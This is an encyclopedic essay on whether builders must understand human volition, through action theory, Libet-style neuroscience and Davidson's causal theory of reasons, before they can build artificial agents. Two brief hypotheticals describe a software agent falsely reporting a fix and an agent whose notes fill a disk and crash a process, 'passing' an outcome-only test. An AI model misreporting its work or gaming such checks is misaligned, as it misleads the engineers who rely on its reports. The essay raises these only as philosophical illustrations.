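# Must We Understand Human Volition Before We Can Build Artificial Agents?

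## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Whether people must understand human volition before they can build artificial agents is a question in the philosophy of mind and action, with consequences for robotics and machine learning. Those who answer yes accept the prerequisite thesis, which is that nobody can build a genuine artificial agent until people understand the mechanisms by which humans choose and carry out their actions. Opponents reject it on the basis of two views. The functional view is that agency consists in the roles a system's states play in producing behaviour, whatever carries out those roles. The engineering view is that builders can achieve agency by pursuing performance directly, without a theory of the will. A person can hold both views, since the functional view concerns what agency is and the engineering view concerns how to build it.

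A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Suppose an engineer tells one to fix a payment service that fails at random. The system reads logs for an hour, changes a database setting, and finds that the failures continue. It drops that plan for another, and some hours later it reports that two processes were writing to the same record and that it has added a lock. Text came out and files changed, but a printer also produces text and a weather vane also moves, and nobody thinks either of them acts. What would have to be true of the system for the repair to be something it did?

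A chatbot would be a worse example than a software agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models in pure conversation lack a strong distinction between action and communication. A software agent has more chances to take real actions that might contradict its statements. For example, it could report that the lock is in the code when it isn't.

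### Agency and action

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. In the broadest sense it is everywhere, since even acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces the modern form of this narrower conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their conception, all other action derives from intentional action. If you intentionally turn on the light and this alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is also something you did, even though you didn't mean to. The same reasoning applies if the new lock in the payment service slows down another team's reports. Slowing the reports is an unintended action of the system's, provided that the system added the lock intentionally.

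The standard theory of action adds that behaviour is, roughly, an intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The words "in the right way" exclude cases where these states cause the behaviour by a fluke, which philosophers call deviant causal chains. An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, which guides later reasoning and conduct. On this theory, a being has agency if it is organised so that beliefs, desires and intentions would produce the appropriate movements.

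For the repair, the theory requires a belief that two processes were colliding, a desire that the failures stop and an intention to add a lock. On one popular definition, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes from Robert Stalnaker, whether the system has the belief and the desire depends on how it is disposed to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. So if the system would have worked on the network had the logs pointed there, that counts in favour of its having a belief. *AI Wellbeing* considers progressively more demanding theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all of them allow language agents to have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious. It says that it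 is far from obvious that artificial systems qualify on a realist view, which holds that a belief requires the right internal state with the right content. The standard theory does not settle the disagreement, because it names the kinds of state required without specifying what they are made of.

Some philosophers require more. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, requires an agent to respond flexibly to obstacles, revise its information rationally, and have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it. The repair shows at least the outward signs of flexibility and revision. Independence is harder to judge, and O'Brien tests it with an imagined computer. In a certain informational state, this computer has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire-like state that its designer installed and a 20% chance of acting on it, so the designer does not directly determine what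 happens. Yet the computer may still be only a "site" where causal processes occur, without exercising control itself, and chance does not supply that control. Defenders of the standard theory reply that a richer psychology, with states that keep guiding the behaviour as it unfolds, would remove at least some of the worry. Critics raise the same worry about the standard theory of human action, arguing that describing action as a chain of mental and bodily events leaves out the person.

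### Volition

Volition is the set of processes by which a person chooses, starts, sustains and stops their own actions. Definitions in the literature differ somewhat. In *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard (2019) describes it as a capacity for endogenous action, meaning action that comes from within, especially when it has a goal, and says some other animals have it too. In the talk *Beyond Volition*, Haggard (2023) used the term for the cognitive processes that implement choice and initiation, and added that psychology and neuroscience have struggled to define it. *Functional localization and categorization of intentional decisions in humans*, a review of brain-imaging work, contrasts voluntary behaviour with reflexes such as the knee-jerk, then narrows volition to choices that differences in reward do not sufficiently explain. By that definition,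 taking the better-paid of two jobs purely for the pay is not a clear example of volition. Roskies (2010), in *How Does Neuroscience Affect Our Conception of Volition?*, says there is no clear concept of volition, only intuitive ideas.

This looseness is a problem for the prerequisite thesis, because anyone who says we must understand volition first has to say what must be understood. Starting a finger movement and persevering for a week may share few mechanisms. In the payment example, the engineer started the work, and the system sustained it, changed course and stopped without help. The philosopher Sven Nyholm takes such dependence on human prompting as a reason to see machine agency as collaboration, with people initiating and supervising. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that a system may act during some phases and lie dormant between them, like a hibernating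 animal, and that long assignments, such as a drone's watch over a coastline, leave room for initiative. This reply seems right, since employees also begin much of their work on request, but it does not show that anything in the machine resembles what keeps an employee at the task.

In an older philosophical use of the word, volitionists hold that every overt action originates in a volition, a special act of the will that is itself wholly uncaused. The usual objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, is that they treat as basic what needs explaining. If they were right, there would be no mechanism behind a volition to study or copy, and the prerequisite thesis would not make sense.

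### Functionalism about the mind

Functionalism is the doctrine that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) entry gives a deliberately crude example. In this example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A certain kind of nerve activity might play this role in humans, and something made of silicon might play it in a Martian or an android, which would then be in pain too. Combined with the standard theory of action, functionalism gives a simple way to build an artificial agent, which is to find or make states that play the roles of belief, desire and intention.

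Functionalists disagree about where the description of the roles should come from. Analytic functionalists take it from common sense about how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour, while psychofunctionalists take it from experimental psychology. Psychofunctionalism gives the prerequisite thesis some support, because if only research can reveal what role an intention plays, nobody can say what an artificial intention would be until that research is done. The support is limited, since someone could still build a machine that has intentions without being able to say whether it has them. The philosopher Ned Block also charged psychofunctionalism with chauvinism, because it denies our mental states to creatures whose inner states share the rough causal pattern of ours but differ in detail. Many psychofunctionalists accept this consequence and see nothing wrong with it.

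### The three claims behind the thesis

The prerequisite thesis rests on claims that people often assert in one breath:

- The capability claim: without human-like mechanisms, a machine will fail at tasks that agents can do.
- The constitutive claim: without human-like mechanisms, a machine is not an agent, however well it performs.
- The knowledge claim: people cannot put a mechanism into a machine unless they first understand it.

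The capability claim is a prediction, and a machine that did the tasks without the mechanisms would refute it. The constitutive claim is about what agency is, so no machine's performance could refute it. The knowledge claim is about what builders need to know.

With the constitutive claim as its starting point, the argument runs as follows.

1. A genuine agent must have human-like mechanisms of volition.
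2. People can give a machine such mechanisms only if they first understand them.
3. Therefore people can build a genuine artificial agent only if they first understand the mechanisms of human volition.

The capability claim leads to step 1 only with an extra premise, that a genuine agent can do the tasks in question. If nothing can do them without human-like mechanisms, a genuine agent must have those mechanisms. Either the capability claim, with this premise, or the constitutive claim is enough to support step 1, and any view that accepts one of these claims is a replication view. But a replication view alone implies only that the machine must be like us inside. The knowledge claim, at step 2, adds that its builders must know how we work.

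An opponent can therefore reject the argument at either step. Rejecting step 1 means giving up both replication claims, since each supports it independently. Rejecting step 2 is compatible with the replication view, since a machine might have to reproduce human volition and its builders might manage that without knowing how they did it. An opponent can also consistently accept step 2 and reject step 1, holding that human volition is far too obscure for engineers to copy but that this is no obstacle because agents do not need it.

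Writers on agency often stop short of the full claim. In a thesis on naturalising agency, Potter writes that the natural sciences still lack a robust understanding of agency, and that the concept is fast becoming critical for the ethics and design of artificial intelligence. This comes close to the knowledge claim, but a concept can matter to design even if designers don't have to understand it before they can build.

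### Understanding a mechanism and reproducing it

We understand a mechanism if we can explain how it works, and we reproduce it if we make another instance of it. Neither guarantees the other, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Somebody reproduces the mechanism, or some process does | Nobody reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker or investigator understands it** | An engineer who knows how feedback works builds a thermostat | A neuroscientist works out a circuit in the brain and builds nothing |
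| **The maker or investigator does not understand it** | Evolution produced agents and understood nothing | A toymaker with no idea how people decide builds a clockwork doll that decides nothing |

The cases in the lower left cell are a problem for the knowledge claim. A defender may dismiss evolution as irrelevant to engineering because it took a very long time and had no builder. Parents are harder to dismiss, because they produce new human agents, complete with the mechanisms of volition, and almost none of them could explain those mechanisms. A defender can fairly reply that parents only start a process that puts the mechanisms in, but this reply exposes an ambiguity in "putting in". If it means installing by design, part by part, the knowledge claim is close to a truism and no longer supports step 2, because a machine might acquire a mechanism that nobody installed. If it means bringing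 the mechanism about in any way, the claim does support step 2, but it is an empirical claim that could well be false.

Machine learning makes the ambiguity matter. Developers train a language model by adjusting it to reduce its errors in predicting text. List cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that this training could produce states that play the role of beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate representation of the world helps with prediction. They hold that whether it does so is largely an empirical question. The convergence claim is the more general idea that training for broad enough performance produces some of the inner structure found in natural agents, though nobody designed it. Anyone who accepts this claim for the mechanisms of volition has to reject step 2.

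### What makes acting possible and what acting is

Explanations of agency can also be enabling or constitutive. An enabling explanation describes what makes a system able to act, while a constitutive explanation describes what its acting consists in. For example, a steady supply of blood to the brain enables a person to decide, but deciding does not consist in having a blood supply. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers a constitutive account when it identifies the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models, which are models of what would follow from one's different possible actions.

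Philosophers make the same distinction in a debate about autonomy. Traditional theories can easily accept that other people may be causally necessary for someone to grow into an autonomous person. Andrea Westlund, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, makes the stronger claim that responsiveness to others is part of what autonomy is. The distinction also matters when discoveries about the brain are used to support the prerequisite thesis. A finding that some circuit starts human movements directly explains how humans are able to act. To support the constitutive claim, a philosopher must also argue that any kind of agent needs that circuit or something very like it.

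Evidence of agency is also distinct from agency itself. List compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not what makes them able to. In List's view, the usefulness of explaining a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals is likewise a sign of agency, not its definition. Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" List adapts, sometimes treats that usefulness as the definition.

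### Free will, responsibility and consciousness

Many philosophers, O'Brien notes, presuppose that there are intentional agents who are not fully autonomous, free or morally responsible, such as children, sophisticated animals and adults acting under duress. List defines free will as the combination of intentional agency, alternative possibilities to choose from, and control over the resulting action by the agent's own intentional states. He places free will closer to plain agency than many others do, because he thinks that explaining a system's behavior by its goals already presupposes that it had options. On his account, moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which he thinks other animals largely lack. So if the repair destroys a customer's records, one can ask whether the system did it without asking whether anyone may blame it.

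On List's account, consciousness, the having of experiences from a first-person point of view, is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A being could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, or experience a great deal without controlling anything. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, separates the feeling of control from the objective facts about who did what. Davidson gives an everyday example of action without conscious reasoning, in which a cook adds spice to a stew to improve the taste but doesn't have that thought in mind. For Davidson, it is enough that the cook would have reasoned that way if aware of the relevant attitudes. Few philosophers would accept that all human action might be like this.

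Other authors reject this separation. Dennett connects the kinds of free will worth wanting with moral responsibility, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues connect free will with consciousness. *Circular causality in volition* defines volition as a conscious act of choosing or deciding, and Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, opposes the idea that the will can work unconsciously. If volition is conscious by definition, the prerequisite thesis becomes far more demanding, since engineers would also have to wait for a theory of consciousness.

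## What neuroscience knows about how humans decide and start to act

Anyone who wants to reproduce the mechanisms of human volition needs a description of them. Haggard's 2019 review of the neuroscience offers one, with two restrictions. It deals only with volition that ends in bodily movement, because experimenters can measure a movement, and it sets aside the capacity to hold an action back. Within those limits Haggard describes five marks of voluntary action:

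- Internal generation: no outside stimulus triggers the action, so it is not a reflex.
- Decisional control: the person acts because of a decision about the present situation, and not out of habit.
- Goal-directedness: the person acts for a reason, typically to bring about some state they value.
- Spontaneity: people and animals sometimes do something out of the ordinary for no apparent reason.
- Subjective experience: the person is aware of acting and of having started the action. Sleepwalkers lack this awareness, and people who sneeze know that they are sneezing but also know that they did not choose to.

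Haggard thinks no single mark of volition is necessary, though several together may be enough. He also notes that some marks conflict. For example, an action done for a reason is not spontaneous in the sense above. An engineer would want a more precise criterion, because two machines could satisfy different marks and both have some claim to volition.

Internal generation is especially hard to define. A sudden pain in the abdomen makes a person double up, and few people would call that movement voluntary, even though its cause is inside the body. Voting seems highly voluntary, yet it depends on many things outside the voter, such as the candidate's record, the party's manifesto and even the position of a name on the ballot paper. Haggard proposes that a reflex follows from one identifiable stimulus, while a voluntary action draws together so much information over so long a time that nobody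 can identify a single trigger. By this definition, internal generation comes in degrees and does not require nerve cells, so the software agent that read logs for an hour before changing a database setting would have some of it.

Goal-directedness also breaks down into parts that a machine might have. On Haggard's account, the agent must represent a goal, value it, recognise that it has not yet reached the goal but could do so by acting, and remember which actions lead to which outcomes. Spontaneity seems even easier to build into a machine. In the thought experiment of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Choosing at random would have saved it, and any computer can do something close enough to that. Subjective experience is the exception, because researchers do not agree on what would give it to a machine.

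Brass and Haggard (2008) divided volition differently, into decisions about what to do, when to do it, and whether to do it at all. In the payment example, the system has to decide what to change and whether the change is worth making. It hardly has to decide when to act, because the program that runs the language model prompts it for the next step as soon as the last one ends. Much of the best-known laboratory work on volition, by contrast, is about how people decide when to act.

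### Where voluntary movements start

Psychologists usually control what goes into the mind and measure what comes out. This is difficult with volition, because an action the experimenter brings about no longer looks voluntary. The most common solution is to compare actions done on instruction with the same actions when participants choose the details themselves.

Studies of brain damage and brain stimulation have also helped to identify the regions involved. The supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, appears to drive movements that people start themselves, while the premotor cortex, on the outer surface, appears to drive movements guided by external cues. In monkeys, damage to the supplementary motor area reduced spontaneous movement but left responses to visual cues intact, and damage to the premotor cortex had the opposite effects. When surgeons stimulated the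 supplementary motor area in awake patients, some felt an urge to move a particular body part, although nothing moved. A stronger current often moved the same part. Stimulation of a deeper region, the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, produced something more like a will to persevere, which one patient described as a feeling of having to push harder to get through.

Haggard is cautious about these reports. The stronger current may have spread to neighbouring motor cortex, and stimulating the parietal cortex, further back, can also make patients want to move. Nobody knows how similar the two experiences are. Even if those doubts were resolved, the studies would show where parts of the process happen, but not how the brain chooses which movement to make or when to make it, which someone would need to know to design a copy.

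### Libet's experiment and the readiness potential

Kornhuber and Deecke (1965) asked people to move at their own pace while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. In any single recording, background activity hid the signal that preceded the movement. But when the researchers aligned many recordings at the moment of movement and averaged them, they found a slow build-up of negative voltage, often beginning a second or more beforehand. They named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential, and took it as a sign that the brain was preparing to move.

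Benjamin Libet and colleagues (1983) compared when this build-up starts with when people become aware of wanting to move. Their participants watched a spot circle a clock face and made a small hand movement whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. On average, the urge came 206 milliseconds before the movement. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, the readiness potential had started about 350 milliseconds before the urge, which puts it more than half a second before the movement.

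Libet concluded that unconscious brain activity causes both the movement and the experience of willing it, but he thought that a person could still consciously veto the movement before it began. Some psychologists have gone further and argued that the brain constructs the experience of willing to make sense of a movement already under way.

Haggard considers this stronger reading oversold. It does not easily explain why the patients felt an urge under stimulation, because there was no movement for their brains to make sense of. It also implies that people with Tourette syndrome experience their tics as voluntary, which they do not. Further evidence comes from Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008), who asked people to move from time to time, but to hold back if they heard a tone after they had begun to intend a movement. They estimated from the timing of the remaining movements that people could detect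 an intention 1.42 seconds before moving if prompted to check. A person who reconstructed the intention only after moving could not have responded to the tone.

Libet's interpretation matters to the prerequisite thesis mainly because it assumes that the readiness potential reflects a dedicated process of deciding to move. If that assumption is right, people building artificial agents have a specific process to study and copy.

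### A model in which noise sets the moment

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that there may be no such process. They started from a standard model of perceptual decisions, in which the brain adds up evidence until the total crosses a threshold. Participants in Libet's task have no evidence about when to move, so in the new model the brain adds up its own random activity instead. During each short interval of time, dt, the total x changes by

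dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt

Here I is a small constant push towards moving, which Schurger and colleagues call urgency. It reflects the participants' knowledge that they are supposed to move before long. The leak, k, drains more activity away the larger x becomes. The noise comes from ξ, a random number drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and c sets its size. Random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of time, which is why the last term contains √dt. The person becomes committed to moving when x reaches a threshold.

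The values that best fitted the participants' behaviour were 0.11 for I, 0.5 for k and 0.298 for the threshold, with c set at 0.1. Schurger and colleagues ran the model in steps of a thousandth of a second, but one-second steps are enough to illustrate it. In this example, x starts at zero and the random draws for five seconds are 0.5, −1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.8.

| Second | x at the start | Push minus leak (0.11 − 0.5x) | Noise (0.1 × ξ) | x at the end |
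|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.110 | +0.050 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.160 | +0.030 | −0.100 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.090 | +0.065 | +0.025 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.180 | +0.020 | +0.040 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.240 | −0.010 | +0.080 | 0.310 |

In the fifth second, x passes the threshold of 0.298, and the person then moves. At that point the leak is stronger than the push, so the noise carries x over the threshold. Without noise, x would level off at 0.22, which is I divided by k, and the person would never move. With different random noise, the same person might move much sooner or much later.

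In the model, the readiness potential results from how researchers compute it. Every run ends with x crossing the threshold from below. If you line up many runs at that point and average them, the average climbs smoothly to the threshold, even though individual runs wander up and down. The average leaves out similar rises that fell back without producing a movement.

Sixteen people performed Libet's task. Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings using only how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential. It accounted for 96% of the variation over time in the potential averaged across the 14 people who had a measurable one.

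They also tested a new prediction by playing clicks at random moments and telling participants to press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity is always drifting towards and away from the threshold, people should respond fastest when a click happens to come while activity is near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage before the click was more negative on the trials with the fastest third of responses than on those with the slowest third, even though participants could not predict when a click would come. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early, which counts against the alternative explanation that people grew readier to move as they waited.

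On the accumulator model, the decision is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is also when Schurger's participants reported feeling the urge to move. This largely removes the delay between decision and awareness found in the traditional reading of Libet's timings, in which the brain has decided to move by the time the readiness potential begins and the person finds out later. It would also explain why Libet's participants could time a touch on the skin to within about 50 milliseconds yet seemed to notice their own decisions so late.

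The accumulator model covers only the last stage of the process. Schurger and colleagues compare this stage to reaching for a cup of coffee while reading the newspaper. You put the cup within reach because you want to drink from it, and random activity may settle exactly when you reach for it. The model does not explain why you want the coffee, or why you choose it over a muffin when you clearly prefer coffee. A programmer could write the accumulator in a dozen lines, and nobody would think the resulting program was an agent.

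Researchers still disagree about whether the brain works this way. Schurger and colleagues say their results offer a possible explanation of the readiness potential but don't prove it. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had participants wait for a target to appear on a screen, sometimes for a long time, with the option of pressing a key to skip the wait. In the second and a half before a skip, brain activity became more alike from trial to trial, and more so when people chose the moment than when they skipped on instruction. Haggard explains that to fit this result, the researchers had to add a setting to the accumulator that reduced the noise before voluntary actions. The brain may therefore be controlling its own noise and not simply waiting for it. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential,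 Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) also changed the noise, because real neural noise at one moment is correlated with the noise just before it, while the original model drew each value independently.

Researchers also dispute whether the readiness potential marks a conscious intention. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, sounded a tone at random moments while people waited to press a key. Participants then had to stop themselves from moving and say whether they had already been preparing to press. An earlier study of this kind had found a build-up of voltage before the tone only when people said yes, which suggested that the potential marks a conscious intention. When Gavenas and colleagues excluded the trials on which people failed to stop in time, the build-up had no relation to what people reported. When they grouped those trials with the "yes" trials,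 the apparent relation returned. Their modelling suggests that people can consult the accumulating activity when asked, but that the early potential does not mark the start of an intention. They acknowledge that a rival model, in which activity rises in a straight line with a randomly varying slope, can fit many of the same facts.

### Choices with and without reasons

Most of these experiments asked people to make a pointless movement whose timing did not matter. Researchers did this because a choice that no reason dictates can look like the purest case of freedom. But the decisions people hold one another responsible for are usually made for reasons.

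*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary choices. Participants first rated 50 non-profit organisations by how much they would like each to receive $1,000. They then saw the causes in pairs and pressed a left or right key. In the deliberate condition, the key selected the organisation that might receive $1,000. In the arbitrary condition, both organisations might receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The donations were real, although a lottery determined which choices would count. The screen layout and the movements were the same in both conditions. Participants also answered occasional memory questions, to make sure that they read the causes even when the choice made no difference.

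Participants took 2.33 seconds on average to make a deliberate choice and 0.99 seconds to make an arbitrary one. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the causes 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance. Deliberate choices took longer when a participant had rated the two causes almost equally, but arbitrary choices did not. Participants therefore seem to have weighed the causes when choosing deliberately and largely ignored them when choosing arbitrarily.

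Maoz and colleagues analysed data from 18 people and found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but they could not reliably detect one before deliberate choices. A later signal, which reflects preparation of the left or right hand specifically, did not differ between the conditions. The brain apparently prepared the hand in both cases but did not always produce the readiness potential first. To check whether the longer thinking time was responsible, the researchers compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, and the pattern held. The evidence that the potential was completely absent before deliberate choices is less secure than the evidence that it differed, because one of their six analyses was inconclusive, and they allow that it might only be much weaker.

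To explain the result, they extended the accumulator model. One pair of accumulators, in the supplementary motor area, runs mainly on noise, and another runs on how much the person values each option. The choice is determined by whichever accumulator in the relevant pair reaches its threshold first. During a deliberate choice, the noisy pair keeps running but doesn't affect the outcome, so its activity shows only a slight slope when aligned to the movement. The researchers call the location of the second pair "Region X" because the model does not depend on where it is. The model also does not explain how people come to value one cause above another, or what part emotion plays in this.

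The difference between arbitrary and deliberate choices matters to the claim that we must understand human volition before we can build artificial agents, because fixing a payment service, like choosing a job, is done for reasons. If noise drives only choices made without reasons, an artificial agent could mostly do without the mechanism that researchers have described most precisely. Maoz and colleagues argue that anyone who extends findings about arbitrary choices to deliberate ones now has to show that the findings carry over.

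Having a reason may not fully explain the difference. In the experiment by Khalighinejad and colleagues, people who skipped the wait did so to save time, yet a clear readiness potential still preceded their key presses. The potential may depend on whether the timing of the action is left open. The skippers could have given up waiting at any point, whereas the donors moved when they had finished weighing two causes. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

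### The sense of agency in people and machines

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. One of its two most influential explanations is the comparator model, which began as a theory of how people learn and control movements. According to the model, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict the resulting sensations, then compares the prediction with the actual sensations. If you turn a knob and feel the click you expected, the two match and you experience the click as your doing. A mismatch weakens or removes that experience.

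*Synthetic agency* (Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi, 2019) compares this model with its main rival, retrospective inference, which holds that people work out after the event whether the outcome fits what they intended. The comparator model cannot easily explain why people with schizophrenia sometimes experience thoughts as coming from somebody else. Background knowledge also affects whether people think they caused an outcome. Legaspi and colleagues imagine a boy who fires a toy gun at a target and misses, but sees the target fall. If other children are shooting, he will probably credit one of them, and if he is alone he will credit himself, although his own movement was the same in both cases. A compromise theory therefore distinguishes an immediate feeling of agency, which comes from the kind of comparison the comparator model describes, from a considered judgement of agency, which also draws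 on beliefs and circumstances.

Experimenters often measure the sense of agency indirectly, through an illusion called intentional binding. When people press a key voluntarily and a tone follows, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. The illusion disappears or reverses when something else moves their finger. It is stronger when they choose what to do than when somebody coerces them.

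Robotics researchers have built versions of the comparator. A moving robot makes noise that interferes with its hearing, and one solution is a network that learns to use the robot's movements to predict that noise. The robot treats sound that matches the prediction as its own, and any other sound produces a large prediction error. Here, builders understood a proposed human mechanism before putting a version of it into a machine, much as the knowledge claim says they must. A machine might need such a mechanism because it will have trouble learning which of its actions work if it cannot tell their effects from other events.

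The robot's success is not evidence that it experiences control. Legaspi and colleagues describe the existing systems as incomplete because a comparator alone does not account for the full human sense of agency. They propose adding causal reasoning, including reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a measure of how easily the system selects an action. In earlier work, two of them modeled the sense of agency mathematically as confidence that one's action caused an outcome, and the model reproduced the results of an intentional binding experiment. They argue that AI researchers already have the tools for a stronger version. If they are right, researchers could build a machine that judges its own authorship as people do, but whether the machine also felt in control would remain an open question.

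### Reasons, effort and levels of control

The most recent work pays more attention to why people act. In a doctoral thesis, Pech (2026) studied four proposed characteristics of voluntary action: the person generates it, controls it, has a reason for it and experiences it. Pech found that these characteristics affected one another. When people could not predict an action's outcome, they prepared for and experienced the action differently, most clearly when they were acting for the sake of the outcome rather than following an instruction. Giving people more relevant reasons strengthened several of the usual signs of volition. Pech proposes effort as another measure of how far a person's will is engaged in an action.

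If the characteristics of volition interact in this way, someone who copied them into a machine one at a time might miss what they do together. But Pech writes that researchers know little about what voluntary action is.

Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, distinguishes three levels at which people can experience control: outcomes, actions and decisions. When you turn on a light, you can feel that you lit the room, that you moved your hand, and that you made up your mind to do it. You can also feel control over a decision without moving, as when you resolve not to reply to an insult. A person under coercion may carry out an action normally while having little control over the decision behind it, and Kong worries that generative AI could influence people's decisions in a similar way before they act. Experimenters have studied outcomes the most and decisions the least,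 although research on decisions would be the most useful to people building software agents, which have no limbs to move.

Kong also questions the measurements that much of this research depends on. Intentional binding may reflect people's belief that one event causes another, or how predictable the tone is, rather than their intention specifically. Studies have found that it often doesn't correlate with what people say about their own control. Kong takes this as a sign that the field lacks a unified theory.

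### Partial models and the prerequisite thesis

Neuroscientists have partial models of human volition but no agreed account of the whole. They can predict how long people will wait before making a pointless movement, though they disagree about the explanation. They know far less about how a person decides for reasons or keeps at a long task. They therefore do not understand the mechanisms of human volition in the sense that the prerequisite thesis requires. A defender of the thesis could reply that understanding some of these mechanisms is enough, but understanding the accumulator and the comparator is not, because programmers have built both without producing anything that people generally accept as an agent.

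If the prerequisite thesis is true, no one should yet have built a genuine artificial agent by design. Its defenders must deny that any system now in use, however capable, is such an agent. They would also have to give up the thesis if they accepted that training had produced an agent by accident.

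## Intentions, reasons and plans as causes of action

Philosophers have analysed how people decide for reasons more than any other part of volition, and in the 1980s computer scientists began to write software based on that analysis. This software is a good test case for the knowledge claim because its builders started with a theory of human intention.

### Reasons as causes

In the 1950s, many philosophers believed that a person's reason for an action could not be a cause of it. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" named a cause of the kneeling. They thought a reason explains an action by redescribing it. For example, when we learn that a driver raised an arm to signal, the movement makes sense because we now see it as a signal.

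Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) reprints the 1963 paper that did most to change this. In that paper, a person's reason for an action consists of a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, believes that exercise will help, and exercises. He has a reason to exercise, but he may be doing it only to impress a colleague. Davidson argues that the man exercises in order to lose weight only if his wish to lose weight and his belief about exercise cause him to do it.

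Redescribing an action can't explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. A driver may know that it is time to signal and raise an arm at the right moment, but do so to wave to a friend. Davidson also answers the objection that beliefs and desires can't be causes because they are states, not events. He points out that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is a state. But his case is partly an argument by elimination, since he says its best support is the lack of any other satisfactory account of what "because" means when we say someone acted because of a reason.

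The same question arises for the software agent that repaired the payment service. Its notes may record that two processes were colliding, which is a good reason to add a lock, but the agent may have added the lock because the code it was copying contained one.

### Why the causal route matters

Davidson's own examples show why the standard theory has to exclude deviant causal chains. In one, which he takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the victim dead and his attempt caused the death, but he does not seem to have killed the victim intentionally. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that an agent does something intentionally only if events roughly follow the course the agent had in mind, which would exclude this case.

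In Davidson's other example, the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. He had a reason to let go, and the reason caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. Requiring that he first form a desire to loosen his hold doesn't solve the problem, because that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

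Bill Brewer says that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant in the climber's case. The climber's thought was a reason to let go, but it loosened his grip only because it was frightening, and an equally frightening thought about something else might have had the same effect. Other philosophers have appealed to control instead, and Frankfurt proposed that an action is a movement under the agent's guidance. *On deviant causal chains* maintains that no general criterion is needed.

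A machine could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the software agent decides that stopping one of the two processes would end the failures, and writes such long notes about this that they fill the disk. The full disk crashes that process, and the failures end. The agent had the goal and a correct belief about how to achieve it, and its plan caused the result, but it did not carry out the plan. This would count as a repair in a test that checked only whether the failures had stopped.

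Deviant chains are also a problem for some recent definitions of artificial agency. *Active Inference* (2026) defines agency as the capacity for actions that are based on mental states, rational in light of them, and causally explained by them. The climber's loosening of his grip meets all three conditions if they are read literally.

These cases show that whether something is an action depends on how it was caused, but not that actions must be caused as they are in humans. A functionalist can accept that the causal history matters, because a state's role includes how it produces behaviour. To derive the constitutive claim from deviant causal chains, a philosopher would have to show that only human-like mechanisms can cause behaviour in the right way, and philosophers do not yet agree on what the right way is, even in humans.

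Davidson also argued that there are no strict laws about events described in psychological terms, even though every mental event is also a physical one. If he is right, and understanding volition means knowing such laws, then nobody will ever understand it, and the prerequisite thesis implies that we can never build artificial agents. Defenders of the thesis therefore need a less demanding standard of understanding.

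### Intentions as plans

In 1963, Davidson did not consider intention a separate mental state. He later changed his mind, partly because someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever doing anything about it. In a simpler case, a person may want something and know how to get it, but not act because they never connect the desire with the belief.

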